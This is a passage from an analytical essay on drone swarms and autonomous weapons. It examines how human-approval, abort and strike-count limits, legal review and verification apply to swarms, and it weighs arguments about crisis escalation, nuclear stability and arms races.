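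The judgement also goes out of date during the attack. Ten minutes in, the last truck may have stopped beside a school, or its crew may have surrendered. The law of armed conflict forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and destroying the fiftieth truck may bring little advantage once the other 49 are destroyed. An officer who approved each strike could stop after 30 trucks if the advantage of destroying more no longer justified the expected harm.

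One officer who looks at the whole column can estimate the total harm, which 13 officers with separate screens may miss. Approving the targets as a group is a reasonable substitute for approving each one when they are close together, clearly military and unlikely to mix with civilians before the attack ends.

The directive counts a homing missile as semi-autonomous if its users do what they can to ensure that only selected targets are in its "acquisition basket", roughly the area its sensor covers when it switches on. This condition is much harder for a swarm to meet when the trucks it is chasing scatter. The basket of one missile above a road may be a short stretch of tarmac, but 50 drones chasing trucks in all directions have 50 baskets, which together could cover most of the valley and its farm traffic.

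The directive already allows for the fact that people cannot approve every shot when defending against sudden or mass attacks. Autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against such attacks do not need the senior review if an operator supervises them and they select only equipment, not people, as targets. The exemption also covers weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles. A swarm built to shoot down incoming drones might therefore avoid the review, while a swarm built to hunt trucks would need it.

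### An order to stop

An order to abort scales better than approval because one message can cover every drone, but every drone has to receive it. If each of 50 drones independently has a 99% chance of receiving the order, the chance that all 50 do is about 61%. A second broadcast under the same conditions would raise this to 99.5%.

Jamming makes the figures worse because failures are no longer independent. A jammer that cuts off the ten drones behind a hill may block the second broadcast to them as well as the first. The limit then fails for those ten drones, just as it would for a single drone in the same place. The OFFSET team could not recall its falling drones for several minutes, even with no enemy present.

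A designer can avoid depending on the abort message by making each drone's permission to attack expire. For example, a drone might be allowed to attack only if it has received a "continue" signal in the last ten seconds. At 20 metres a second, a drone that loses contact flies at most 200 metres before it has to hold fire. This works for any number of drones, but it lets an enemy stop the attack by jamming the signal, as waiting for approval does.

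Under the GGE on LAWS draft, states should ensure that weapons can be deactivated in time "and/or" can destroy or deactivate themselves. The draft does not require drones to stop when they lose contact. Under a literal reading, a drone with a self-destruct timer set for 30 minutes would comply even if nobody could stop it during that time. This protection is weak for one drone and weaker for 50 drones searching for targets.

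### Bounds that each drone can check, and one it cannot

Limits on area and time carry over easily because each drone can check its position against a boundary on its own map and its flight time against its own clock, whatever the others are doing. An enemy who fakes satellite navigation signals can mislead a drone about its position, but this can happen to a lone drone too. The Department of Defense directive adds a useful default by requiring a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within its limits to end it or ask an operator.

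A limit on target type works the same way, since each drone can carry the same target list. But if the recognition software mistakes one model of harvester for a missile launcher, 50 drones running it will all make that mistake. The swarm could then destroy every harvester in a valley, rather than the one that a lone drone might destroy.

The ICRC proposes two stricter limits of this kind. It would prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and it would restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature. A missile launcher is military by nature, but a farmhouse becomes a lawful target only through its location, purpose or use, for instance while soldiers fire from it. Both proposals apply to each target separately, so they carry over unchanged to a swarm of any size. They would also remove some of the hardest assessments required of the software,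 such as whether the soldiers have left the farmhouse.

The December draft lists "the number of engagements" among the things states should restrict, and this may be its most useful limit for swarms. Suppose a commander allows a swarm of 50 one-way drones to make ten strikes. Each drone can strike only once, so none can break the limit alone, and the group needs to keep count. After four strikes, jamming splits the swarm in two. Each half has a record of four strikes and calculates that six remain. If both halves use all six, the swarm makes 16 strikes in total.

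The designers could instead give ten of the drones permission for one strike each before launch and the others none. The swarm can then never exceed ten strikes, however it splits, but it may make fewer. If defenders shoot down four of the ten before they strike, only six strikes remain, unless a drone can pass its permission to another. Such a transfer can be safe if the first drone gives up its permission before the second receives it, because a lost message can then only reduce the number of strikes.

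### Testing and review before use

The Department of Defense directive partly addresses the problem that tests of single drones reveal little about a swarm. It requires both realistic tests against an enemy who adapts and analysis of emergent behaviour. It also provides for further testing when a system acquires a new "operating state". A swarm that loses 20 of its 50 drones, or splits in two, could enter a state that nobody has tested. A careful approval would therefore set a range, such as 30 to 50 drones in radio contact, outside which the swarm must stop attacking, though the directive does not require such a range.

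The December draft would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Because the rule concerns effects, a swarm whose drones take unpredictable routes could comply if they all stay in one box of airspace and attack only the trucks an officer has selected. Compliance would be much harder to show if the selection of targets emerged from the drones' interactions.

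A later draft also required autonomous weapons to operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way. IANS, citing *The Washington Post*, reported that the US and Russian delegations got both words removed in September. The requirement would have been especially hard for emergent swarms to meet. The final report still restricts weapons that cannot operate within the law of armed conflict.

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to check whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its directive on autonomous weapons requires legal reviews of both new and modified systems.

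A swarm may differ from single drones only in its software. If the Pentagon puts the Hivemind coordination software on its LUCAS drones, the airframe and warhead stay the same, so a lawyer who reviewed only a single drone might find nothing new. The GGE on LAWS draft recommends a new review when changes significantly affect how a weapon selects targets or its expected effects. The condition about expected effects matters most for coordination software, because 40 drones arriving together can start a fire or collapse a building when one drone could not.

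Mixed swarms, like those in the Pentagon's orchestrator contest, are harder to review. Five types of vehicle allow 31 possible mixtures, not counting different numbers of each type. Reviewers cannot examine every mixture at every size, so they would have to approve rules for combining vehicles and check that commanders follow them.

Rules also need people to carry them out, because someone has to notice when the conditions a swarm was approved for change. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Officials on four said their projects' requirements did not match the department's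 principles for responsible AI. The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

### Tracing an attack through many machines

Suppose drone seven mistakes a farm truck for a missile launcher and sends the truck's position to the others. Drone twelve is closest and destroys the truck. Its log records only that it attacked a launcher reported by drone seven. The attack also destroys that log, so investigators would need a copy sent elsewhere beforehand. If defenders have since shot down drone seven, the picture that caused the mistake may be gone too.

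A lone drone can also lose its log, but investigators can usually understand a surviving log without one from another machine. A swarm therefore needs a group record. Each drone would have to store its neighbours' important messages with accurate times and pass copies back when it could. Short messages need little capacity. Even the underwater link of 2,000 bits a second in the earlier example could carry a 200-byte entry in under a second.

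The record must also show which people made the decisions. The GGE on LAWS draft states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and asks governments to be able to investigate incidents. In the farm truck case, investigators would want to know who approved the target list, what that person could see at the time, and who decided that drones might act on one another's reports. The Department of Defense directive requires that the relevant staff be able to audit technologies and data sources. That requirement could cover all of this information if the department applied it to the swarm's messages as well as to each drone.

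International support for such records has weakened. IANS reports that the expert group's September text dropped references to explainability and traceability, which would help investigators reconstruct how software reached a targeting decision.

### Can anyone control a swarm?

Many governments and campaigners see meaningful human control as the purpose of all these limits, and one disagreement about what that standard requires concerns swarms. The chair of a 2016 United Nations meeting of experts summarised the worry that it was unclear how people could keep such control over the use of force once swarms of autonomous weapons were fighting. Some experts go further and argue that nobody can meaningfully control a swarm because it is inherently unpredictable.

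Ekelhof and Persi Paoli accept that people cannot directly control every drone in a swarm, and add that such control would be counterproductive. They argue that people can still control the swarm through the orders they give, the design of its internal command structure and the method they choose for coordinating it. Armed forces have never relied only on the person who fires to control the use of force. Political leaders and senior commanders set the aims and restrictions, and officers below them turn these into tasks. Analysts nominate some targets and leave out others. A tactical commander directs the attack, and a swarm operates within all these decisions.

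Swarms can remain under human control even if nobody steers each drone. An artillery officer cannot steer a shell after firing it, but still controls the attack by choosing the target, the ammunition and the moment. People supervising a swarm as it destroys an approved column have more control than the officer, because they can still call it off.

The reply is weaker for a swarm that searches for its own targets without a link. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe command as deciding what to do, and control as carrying out the decision, monitoring the results and feeding them back to the commander. They accept that control is impossible without some feedback. By this account, an officer who sends a jammed swarm to hunt trucks for an hour exercises command but has very little control until the hour is over. The less the valley changes during that hour, the better the plan can substitute for control.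 The same is true of a lone drone on the same mission, though it can do less damage before anyone learns of a mistake.

Spreading control over many people can also make responsibility harder to assign. If one officer set the boundary, another approved the target list and a contractor chose the auction rule, each can blame the others when the swarm strikes a farm truck. This is more a reason to keep better records than a reason not to plan, but it means a long chain of command is not by itself evidence of meaningful control.

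US policy may be moving towards lighter supervision. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, but did not publish, revised targeting doctrine that describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report on NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements can be true because the official was describing the present.

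### The Geneva mandate of November 2026

On 21 November 2026, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. They did not decide whether it would be legally binding. A News, a Turkish broadcaster, reports that the expert group will recommend whether to make it a binding protocol. Members generally decide by consensus, so one government can block a stronger text.

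Supporters of a treaty had wanted an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. By November, nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of a binding ban on weapons that kill without a final human order, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC had also called for negotiations to begin in 2027, arguing that years of discussion had produced a sufficient basis. After the conference, it regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that, the month before, 163 states had backed a resolution in a United Nations committee calling for negotiations on an instrument.

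Ziegler reports that the United States was among the opponents of a mandate for a binding treaty. Russia had long taken a similar position. Kommersant's *WP*, published in September, reports that Russia opposes a binding instrument and considers existing humanitarian law sufficient.

The Russian argument has some merit for swarms. Existing law already forbids an indiscriminate attack, whether one drone carries it out or 50 do. But it does not settle whether one approval may cover 50 strikes, whose count applies when a swarm splits, or whether a limit applies to each drone or to the whole group. Governments could answer these questions differently while all claiming to follow the same law. A non-binding text could supply common answers, but a state that disliked them could ignore them with few legal consequences.

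The September changes make that work more difficult. Human Rights Watch told reporters that the final report also no longer refers to the design and development of autonomous weapons, according to IANS. A rule about use alone may come too late for a swarm, because designers decide how it shares information, counts its strikes and behaves without a communications link long before an officer launches it. The text still requires human control and judgement, and the delegates could restore what they removed. The United Nations disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the two-year mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible.

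### What an inspector cannot see

Even a strong treaty would be hard to verify. Two swarms may carry the same cameras, radios, computers and warheads, even though only one waits for an officer's approval before attacking. An inspector who opened every drone would find no difference. Reading the software would help, but armed forces are unlikely to show their targeting code to a rival, and they could install another version after the inspector left.

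Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some existing weapons can operate fully autonomously, but that armed forces field them as semi-autonomous through doctrine and policy alone. Inspecting the outside of such a weapon therefore can't show whether its operators follow those rules.

It is also hard to tell from a swarm's flight whether a person or the software selects the targets. If 50 drones circle for a minute before they attack, an officer may be studying the targets, or the software may be waiting for the last drone to arrive. Wreckage can provide clues, such as the missing antenna in Zaporizhzhia, but a drone with an antenna may also attack without orders. Older arms control agreements could limit silos and bombers, which are large and hard to hide. Inspectors can count drones too, with more difficulty, but they cannot tell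 from the count who selects the targets.

Some researchers, among them the physicist Jürgen Altmann, have therefore proposed recording the human decision. Their "glass box", a counterpart to an aircraft's black box, would store what the operator saw, the order given and the time for each attack. A state could keep these records secret and give a treaty body only a digital fingerprint of each one, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. If another state later questioned an attack, the state holding the record could disclose it, and the treaty body could check it against the fingerprint.

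The fingerprint would prove that nobody had changed the record since the state handed over the code, but not that the record was accurate when it was made. A state could also leave out an attack. Outsiders would notice only if they had their own evidence, such as wreckage with a serial number that matched no record.

A swarm adds some practical difficulties. One-way drones destroy whatever they carry, so the box would have to sit at the control station and record which approval covered each of the 50 strikes. An attack made after the link failed would have no such approval unless an officer had selected the targets beforehand. The box would be better at exposing careless approval. If one officer approved 50 separate strikes in a minute, the times would show an average of 1.2 seconds for each. They would show much less about an officer who looked at a column of trucks for five minutes and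 approved the attack once, because whether five minutes was enough would depend on what was in the column.

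## Strategic arguments for and against swarms being destabilising

A government that cannot tell whether a rival's swarm waits for human approval must consider that it might not. Altmann and Sauer argued in 2017 that swarms able to act without such approval would make crises more dangerous, and other writers have since added arguments on both sides. Almost all of these arguments concern events that have not happened. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, considers it hard to make even a weak empirical claim about how military AI in general will affect nuclear stability. The arguments are still worth examining because many of them depend on much less autonomy than they first appear to.

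### A fight that starts too fast

Altmann and Sauer imagine a severe crisis in which two rivals have deployed swarms close to each other. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Each side expects to lose its drones if it waits for a person to confirm an attack, so each lets its software respond within a fraction of a second.
2. Neither side can test beforehand how the two swarms will interact.
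3. Software sometimes reports attacks that are not happening, for instance because it mistakes sun glint for a rocket flame.
4. A false alarm could therefore start a fight before anyone has time to stop it.

The premise about false alarms is the most likely to be true. Suppose each side keeps 20 swarms in the air throughout a 30-day crisis, and each swarm's software falsely reports an attack once in 10,000 hours. The 40 swarms would fly 28,800 hours in total, so about three false alarms are likely. Cold War warning systems also produced false alarms, from sunlight on clouds and from training tapes loaded by accident. But people then had at least ten minutes to find the mistake, and several hours if the supposed attackers were bombers.

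Testing is also a problem, because each side keeps its software secret from the other. Suppose two armies watch a river crossing with ten drones each, and each swarm is programmed to keep a fifth more drones there than the other side has. The first swarm grows to 12 drones, the second to 15, and they continue in turn to 18, 22, 27, 33, 40 and 48. At ten seconds per adjustment, this takes 80 seconds. Nobody ordered a build-up and no drone has fired, but each commander now sees a large force gathering opposite. Each program would have passed any test its owner ran on it alone. Verbruggen adds that emergent swarms are hard to predict even alone, and harder to predict when they meet other emergent swarms.

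One army can stop this kind of spiral without the other's help. If the first army's software never sends more than 20 drones to the crossing, the build-up ends at 20 against 24, even if the second army never learns about the cap.

The most questionable premise is that drones must shoot back at once. Altmann and Sauer write that the software could respond to signs of attack by evading or counter-attacking. A swarm that only evades does not start a fight. Its owner may lose some drones by waiting, but they are supposed to be cheap. Fifty drones at the price of LUCAS, an American attack drone, would cost $1.75 million, which a government can afford to lose while an officer checks whether an attack is real. The low price that makes large swarms possible therefore also reduces the pressure to use them immediately.

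This reply fails when the swarm is guarding something valuable, such as a warship. The swarm cannot wait, because a missile it fails to stop may sink the ship. Navies have accepted automatic fire in that situation for decades, but their guns shoot at incoming missiles at short range. A swarm could follow the attack back to its source and destroy another ship there, which may be the most dangerous version of the scenario.

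A fight between swarms ends when the drones run out of batteries or explosives, and sending more forces is usually a human decision. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which the fighting continues without a human decision. Leaders program their red lines into fleets of tens of millions of drones, and each breach triggers an automatic attack that breaches another line, until almost everyone is dead. The scenario is logically possible, but it requires governments to have given up the decision to attack at every stage, not just the first.

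The build-up at the river needs coordination autonomy and speed, but no engagement autonomy. Shooting without orders needs engagement autonomy and speed, but two lone drones or two automatic missile defences could do it just as well as two swarms. Piloted drones would at least add a delay of seconds while a pilot reacts.

### The flash crash and the missing circuit breaker

Altmann and Sauer support their argument with cases in which commercial algorithms interacted badly. In 2011, two Amazon sellers' pricing programs pushed an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million within weeks. Two simple rules can cause this. If one program always charges 30% more than its rival and the other charges 1% less, the price rises by nearly 29% each round, and a $100 book passes $23.7 million after about 50 rounds.

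Altmann and Sauer's more serious case is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) puts the losses at a trillion dollars over about 36 minutes and attributes them to trading algorithms with too little oversight. Altmann and Sauer write only that computerised high-frequency trading played an essential role.

The comparison with trading programs is good evidence that competing programs can produce results that none of their owners wanted. It is weaker evidence about speed, because 36 minutes is long enough for people to intervene. Trading programs also interact every day, and small crashes give regulators regular practice in dealing with them. Rival swarms would interact much less often, so there would be fewer opportunities for an accident, but each side would also have less experience of how the other's software behaves.

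Altmann and Sauer mainly emphasise how the market crash ended. Automatic "circuit breakers" suspended trading under rules that an authority had set for all traders. Two rival states have no authority above them that could suspend both their swarms. The destruction of a ship also cannot be reversed in the way that an exchange can cancel a mistaken trade.

The textbook case ended differently, when one of the sellers noticed the price and changed it without any authority over the other. A state can also act alone when the problem is how swarms move, as the cap at the river crossing shows. But if one side's swarm has begun shooting, the other side cannot stop it by holding fire.

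Keeping swarms apart could provide part of a shared circuit breaker. If two swarms that fly at 20 metres a second stay at least 20 kilometres apart, they need more than eight minutes to meet, even if they fly straight at each other. A radar operator can check compliance with this rule, unlike a promise to keep a person in charge of the shooting. But states would still have to agree on the rule, and faster drones would need a greater distance. Altmann and Sauer doubt that any state able to field swarms would accept the loss of capability from an agreement to limit or prevent encounters between them.

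Other versions of the market comparison add little to it, because they repeat the same analogy and are not independent evidence of how likely the danger is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contrasts market crashes, which cost only money, with autonomous weapons that could escalate violence before people intervene. Sauer had already used the comparison in the Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* in 2016, along with the argument that swarm encounters cannot be tested.

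### Using nuclear weapons before losing them

Johnson (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, worries more about what drones could do to nuclear forces than about skirmishes between drones. A nuclear-armed state needs its radars, its command links, and its missile trucks or submarines to retaliate. Swarms might find some of these and disable others. If the state's leaders think they are about to lose their nuclear weapons, they have a reason to use them first. Johnson expects this pressure to be greatest on weaker nuclear powers.

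He says swarms could track missile trucks, or help attacking missiles find their targets and get past defences. They could also jam or destroy air defences and warning radars to clear the way for a larger attack. Underwater, surface and aerial drones could hunt submarines together.

A swarm can appear to threaten nuclear forces even when the attacker does not intend it to. In one of Johnson's examples, the United States programs its UUVs to threaten only China's conventionally armed attack submarines. Chinese commanders might still fear that the UUVs could neutralise their nuclear missile submarines, because China has only a small fleet of them. Similarly, if a swarm attacks a radar or command post that serves both conventional and nuclear forces, the owner cannot be sure which of the two the attacker was targeting.

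Horowitz doubts that finding these weapons would be enough to destroy them. An attacker would have to track all the missile trucks at once, pass their positions to other weapons and hit them before they moved, while their owner tried to hide them. Underwater drones have little room for batteries and sensors, and communicate poorly. Watching even the narrow passages that some submarines must use would take very many sensors. Johnson raises similar objections himself and thinks it implausible that today's slow long-range drones could trail a submarine. But he also cites John Gower, a British rear admiral, who suggests that a fairly even spread of sensors might allow a workable search of the open ocean. Mathematical models can roughly quantify some of these obstacles.

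Johnson answers that perception matters as much as capability. A swarm that could not disarm a rival would still be destabilising if the rival's leaders believed that it could. This is plausible, and Horowitz also thinks that perceptions drive what states do. Horowitz's account of how people come to trust a technology lends Johnson some support. In that account, people tend to overrate a technology at first, then underrate it after it disappoints them, and only later judge it accurately. Lundgren and Wood wrote in 2026 that swarming was not yet a fully mature technology, so swarms may still be at the early stage, when people fear them more than their capabilities justify.

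But an argument based on perception applies to any weapon that people fear, including one that doesn't work. If the danger comes from perception, it is also easier to reduce, because beliefs can change. A navy worried that drones could find its submarines can test this by hunting them with its own drones.

If a frightened government fired nuclear weapons first at a rival that can retaliate, it would bring about the disaster it fears. It is more likely to prepare to launch on warning, or to let local commanders launch if they lose contact with the capital. Johnson and Horowitz both see a danger of riskier launch postures. These make accidental war more likely, but they lead to war less directly than a deliberate first strike would.

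Swarms could also be destabilising if they lead countries to automate parts of their nuclear forces. In *Risky Business*, a summary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Horowitz says that leaders who feel less sure of their ability to retaliate are more likely to use autonomous systems in their nuclear forces. A swarm that threatened one country's submarines could therefore lead that country to automate its missile warning, even if the swarm itself needed human approval at every step.

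*Against racing to AGI* (2025) restates the threat to nuclear forces, citing a 2019 article by Horowitz. In 2026 Horowitz said it was unclear whether AI surveillance would undermine the ability to retaliate, so citing him no longer settles the point.

The threat to nuclear forces comes mainly from large numbers of sensors. As in the earlier example of the missile truck in the valley, coordination autonomy helps, but the drones do not need engagement autonomy. Satellites, piloted drones and accurate missiles could together make a state fear for its nuclear forces in the same way. Johnson acknowledges this more openly than many who cite him. He treats AI as strengthening existing trends towards faster war and mixed nuclear and conventional forces, which he thinks would probably have developed without it. The other weapon he examines in detail is the hypersonic missile.

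### Fifty drones off course

Verbruggen argues that swarms could be misperceived. Operators have difficulty judging the state of their own swarm, and a foreign government has even less information. It probably cannot tell whether the swarm is armed, scouting or doing something harmless. If an unarmed swarm strays across a border because of a fault, the government might mistake it for an attack and respond accordingly.

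One objection is that a single drone can also stray, and a radar operator may not know whether it carries a bomb. Crewed aircraft and ships have always caused the same uncertainty, and missiles can be worse. Johnson points out that a country detecting a hypersonic missile may not know where it is heading, what it is meant to destroy or whether its warhead is nuclear.

Swarms make the number of drones a less reliable sign of intent. If 50 separately piloted drones cross a border together, an observer can reasonably conclude that somebody ordered it, because 50 pilots are unlikely to make the same mistake at once. But one bad map or faulty rule can send a whole swarm of 50 across, and an observer who reasons the same way will mistake the error for a major attack.

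This weakness can also be useful in a crisis, because a government that wants to avoid war can accept the explanation that the swarm malfunctioned, even if it has doubts. But an attacker can offer the same explanation after testing a rival's defences. Horowitz notes that it is especially hard to convince others that a software failure was an accident.

Horowitz proposes an "autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Governments would tell one another about the autonomous systems they deploy, so that an accident is less likely to look deliberate. For example, a government could announce the number of drones, the area and the time before a swarm exercise near a border, so that its neighbour would have some explanation if a swarm strayed. Horowitz thinks the naval agreement only mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. He expects a new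 one to work best in peacetime, and warns that states may refuse to share details that could help a rival improve its own systems.

Misperception depends on the number of drones and on coordination autonomy, because many drones have to make the same error. It does not depend on engagement autonomy, so even a swarm carrying only cameras could cause it. An uncoordinated salvo could also stray together if someone loaded the same wrong route into every drone, but its path would be fixed. A swarm, by contrast, might change formation or turn towards the aircraft sent to inspect it, and either could look hostile.

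### Races in drones and in delegation

Altmann and Sauer argue that swarms will also cause arms races. The components are cheap civilian products. For example, the price of lidar sensors, which help self-driving cars measure distances, had fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars by 2017. The rest is largely software, which a rival can copy or steal. Other countries could therefore quickly match the first to deploy swarms, and each has a reason to hurry for fear of falling behind.

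The premises are mostly sound, though they describe simple autonomous weapons better than capable swarms. An army can copy a program in seconds, but a swarm also needs radios that keep dozens of drones in contact under jamming, which has proved difficult in Ukraine.

Under the 1985 definition of arms-race stability, a rival copying a country's swarms is destabilising only if it pushes that country into a still larger deployment. Two armies that each buy the drones they need and then stop are only modernising. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) makes this objection and adds that a real arms race might end in stable deterrence. It predicts that smaller conflicts will intensify the race in military AI, but describes the resulting increase in the risk of a great-power war as uncertain and possibly modest.

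Copyable software could even reduce the incentive to race. If a lead lasts only until a rival steals the software, states gain less from being first and have less to fear from being second. But a state gains little by holding back if any of a dozen others can build the weapon anyway.

Two arms races are possible, with different causes. One is a race in numbers, in which one side builds more drones and the other responds with more interceptors and more drones of its own. Low cost drives this race, and piloted drones or simple missiles could sustain it without coordinating with each other.

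The other race is over how much authority each side gives to software. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines except where events outpace human reactions. He also accepted that it might have to reconsider if a competitor was more willing to delegate that authority. This race does depend on engagement autonomy. Neither side can see whether the other has stopped requiring human approval, so each could remove its own safeguards because it wrongly suspects that the other already has.

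### When swarms help the defender

Kallenborn notes in *Swords and Shields* that most autonomous weapons so far have served tactical defence. Landmines, which he counts as very simple autonomous weapons, hold ground, and automatic guns protect ships from missiles. He gives two reasons why the next generation might also favour defenders. A defending army knows the ground and can arrange it to confuse an attacker's software, for example with disguised vehicles. Its weapons may also be cheaper, because they need not travel far and can be designed for one place. If defence becomes easier and cheaper, governments have less to gain from a surprise attack and less reason to hurry in a crisis.

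The war in Ukraine provides some evidence that swarms could be stabilising. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* observes that cheap drones and constant surveillance have made massed armoured assaults there end in ruinous losses, and treats such a defensive advantage as stabilising. But people steer most of those drones one at a time, so the war shows what large numbers of cheap drones can do for a defender and very little about coordination among them.

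Kallenborn writes that cheap swarms may overwhelm air defences, letting crewed aircraft follow safely, but that better software may also improve those defences. He does not claim that defence will win overall. His example of unreliable machines is the Uran-9, a Russian combat vehicle that performed badly in Syria and could not use its sensors or weapons while moving. The Uran-9 was remotely controlled, so it is better evidence that complicated vehicles fail in war than that autonomy favours the defender.

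The distinction between attack and defence is also less clear for drones than for mines. A mine stays in place, whereas a swarm guarding a border can later be sent across it. Kallenborn points out that defensive weapons can also support an invasion by protecting the advancing troops. Altmann and Sauer think that swarms favour the attacker because they can strike from many directions at once and keep going after losses.

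Although a swarm that stops tanks may calm a border dispute, effective defence can be destabilising between nuclear rivals. Johnson suggests that a swarm could form a wall against incoming missiles, intercepting some and distracting others. A country with a reliable defence of this kind might feel safer about striking first, because it could hope to stop the weakened retaliation. Its rival would then have a reason to build more missiles, as it would against any other missile defence.

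### Dispersed forces and fights without casualties

Cheap drones could also make armed forces less tempting to attack by letting them spread out. An air force that keeps 40 fighters worth $80 million each at one base could lose $3.2 billion worth of aircraft in a few minutes to a surprise attack. If it instead had 1,000 drones worth $35,000 each, spread across 100 trucks, each truck would carry only $350,000 worth. The attacker would have to find all 100 trucks, and the missile that destroys one may cost more than the drones on it. Missiles with several warheads had the opposite effect, because they made each silo more valuable to destroy.

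The benefit of dispersal depends on what the drones can do. A thousand small drones do not replace 40 fighters in every role, and the attacker may do better to strike the factory, radio network or headquarters that the trucks rely on. Crews that lose contact with headquarters also need permission to act alone, or their drones will be useless. Dispersal therefore makes a first strike less attractive, but it can spread the authority to fight among more people or pass some of it to software. Mobile missile launchers involve the same trade-off, which does not depend on coordination or engagement autonomy.

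Dispersing conventional drones does not protect nuclear weapons kept at a few known sites. Horowitz suggests that uncrewed submarines or aircraft that carried nuclear weapons and stayed out for months might give a country with a small arsenal a more reliable means of retaliation. These vehicles would not have to form a swarm. Horowitz doubts that most countries would risk losing control of such weapons, with Russia a large exception. In 2018 President Putin described an underwater drone that would carry a massive nuclear weapon, though it is disputed whether that system exists.

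Drones could also give leaders a milder way to respond in a crisis. If one country shoots down ten of another's drones, no pilot is killed or captured. The second country can destroy ten drones in return, and both can stop there. Public pressure for revenge might have been much stronger if the first country had shot down a crewed aircraft with ten people aboard.

However, removing the crew may make the first attack easier. Kallenborn argues, as do Altmann and Sauer, that leaders may take more military risks when none of their own soldiers are in danger. Altmann and Sauer add that swarms are cheap and hard to defend against, and conclude that the combination gives governments an incentive to attack first. They concede that none of these features is radically new on its own, and that a weapon's low price does not by itself make leaders more likely to use it.

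Both effects could be real, with drones leading to more small attacks but fewer large ones. Whether that is safer depends on how often small attacks grow into large ones and how leaders react to losing machines. War games and real attacks can help to show both. For drones to limit escalation, both sides also have to lose machines rather than people, and an attack by ten drones on a barracks would spare only the attacker's people. All of this applies to a single piloted drone, and most of it to a cruise missile.

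### Why commanders might keep people in control

Many frightening scenarios assume that armed forces will hand decisions to software they do not fully understand. Horowitz thinks this assumption conflicts with how armed forces usually behave, because they want weapons that attack the right targets. Political leaders also want to decide for themselves whether a conflict escalates. On this view, both commanders and leaders have reasons to keep people in control even without a treaty. Altmann and Sauer partly agree, noting that the risk of autonomous weapons attacking their own side encourages armed forces to keep people involved.

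His evidence fits nuclear weapons better than swarms. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US promised to keep a person in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, but it made no such promise there about conventional drones. An army can stay cautious about a missile warning system for years, but may accept a 5% error rate in a swarm if it is losing a war.

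Human involvement does not always prevent mistakes. Horowitz describes automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement. He gives the example of American Patriot missile crews in 2003, who relied on a system that mistook friendly aircraft for hostile missiles and fired shots, some of them fatal. He expects such overconfidence to be most dangerous when a technology is new, before operators have much experience of its failures.

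Governments also differ in their incentives. A dictator who fears a coup may prefer machines to soldiers who could refuse an order. Horowitz suggests that this could make autocracies more willing to take risks with AI, although many also dislike giving up control. Two rivals may thus have different reasons for caution, and one that holds back may not be able to rely on the other to do the same.

Horowitz criticises the pessimists, but according to NTI he also sees a potentially large risk to crisis stability from conventional uses of autonomy, because fighting at machine speed can mean losing faster as well as winning faster. In his 2026 article, he counters that nuclear powers already plan for defeat in a conventional war and need not panic if it comes quickly. This argument is weaker if the same radars and command links serve both conventional and nuclear forces.

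### What drives each argument

The table sorts the arguments by what they depend on. "Helps" means that coordination makes the effect stronger but is not essential.

| Argument | Main drivers | Coordination autonomy | Engagement autonomy | Does it apply to missiles or piloted drones? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival swarms build up in a spiral | Speed, hidden rules | Needed | Not needed | Only slowly, if people move them |
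| A false alarm starts shooting | Speed | Helps, by making tests harder | Needed | To automatic missile defences, but much less to piloted drones |
| Fear of losing nuclear weapons | Numbers, sensors | Helps | Not needed | Yes, to both |
| A stray swarm looks like an attack | Numbers, shared errors | Mostly needed | Not needed | Partly, since missiles also hide their purpose |
| Race in numbers | Low cost | Not needed | Not needed | Yes, to both |
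| Race to delegate | Speed, secrecy | Not needed | Needed | To automatic missile defences, but not to piloted drones |
| Attacking first becomes easier | Low cost, numbers, no crew | Helps | Not needed | Yes, to both |
| Defence becomes cheaper | Low cost, numbers | Helps | Not needed | Yes, to both |
| Dispersed forces tempt nobody | Low cost, numbers | Helps | Not needed | Yes, to both |
| Leaders can respond without casualties | No crew | Not needed | Not needed | Yes, to both |

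GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* summarises an earlier talk by Horowitz, which centred on two features of autonomous weapons, their speed and the reduced human control over them. These features explain the arguments about the spiral, the false alarm and the race to delegate. The other arguments depend mostly on having many cheap, uncrewed vehicles.

If every country accepted and obeyed a ban on engagement autonomy, a false alarm could no longer start shooting without a person's approval. If each country also believed the others were complying, none would have reason to race towards delegation. But swarms could still search for missile trucks, stray over borders and crowd a river crossing. Limits on how many drones a country may fly near a rival's border or submarine routes would reduce those dangers more than the ban would, and would apply whether or not the drones coordinated.

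## Mathematical models of swarms against air defences, submarines and missile launchers

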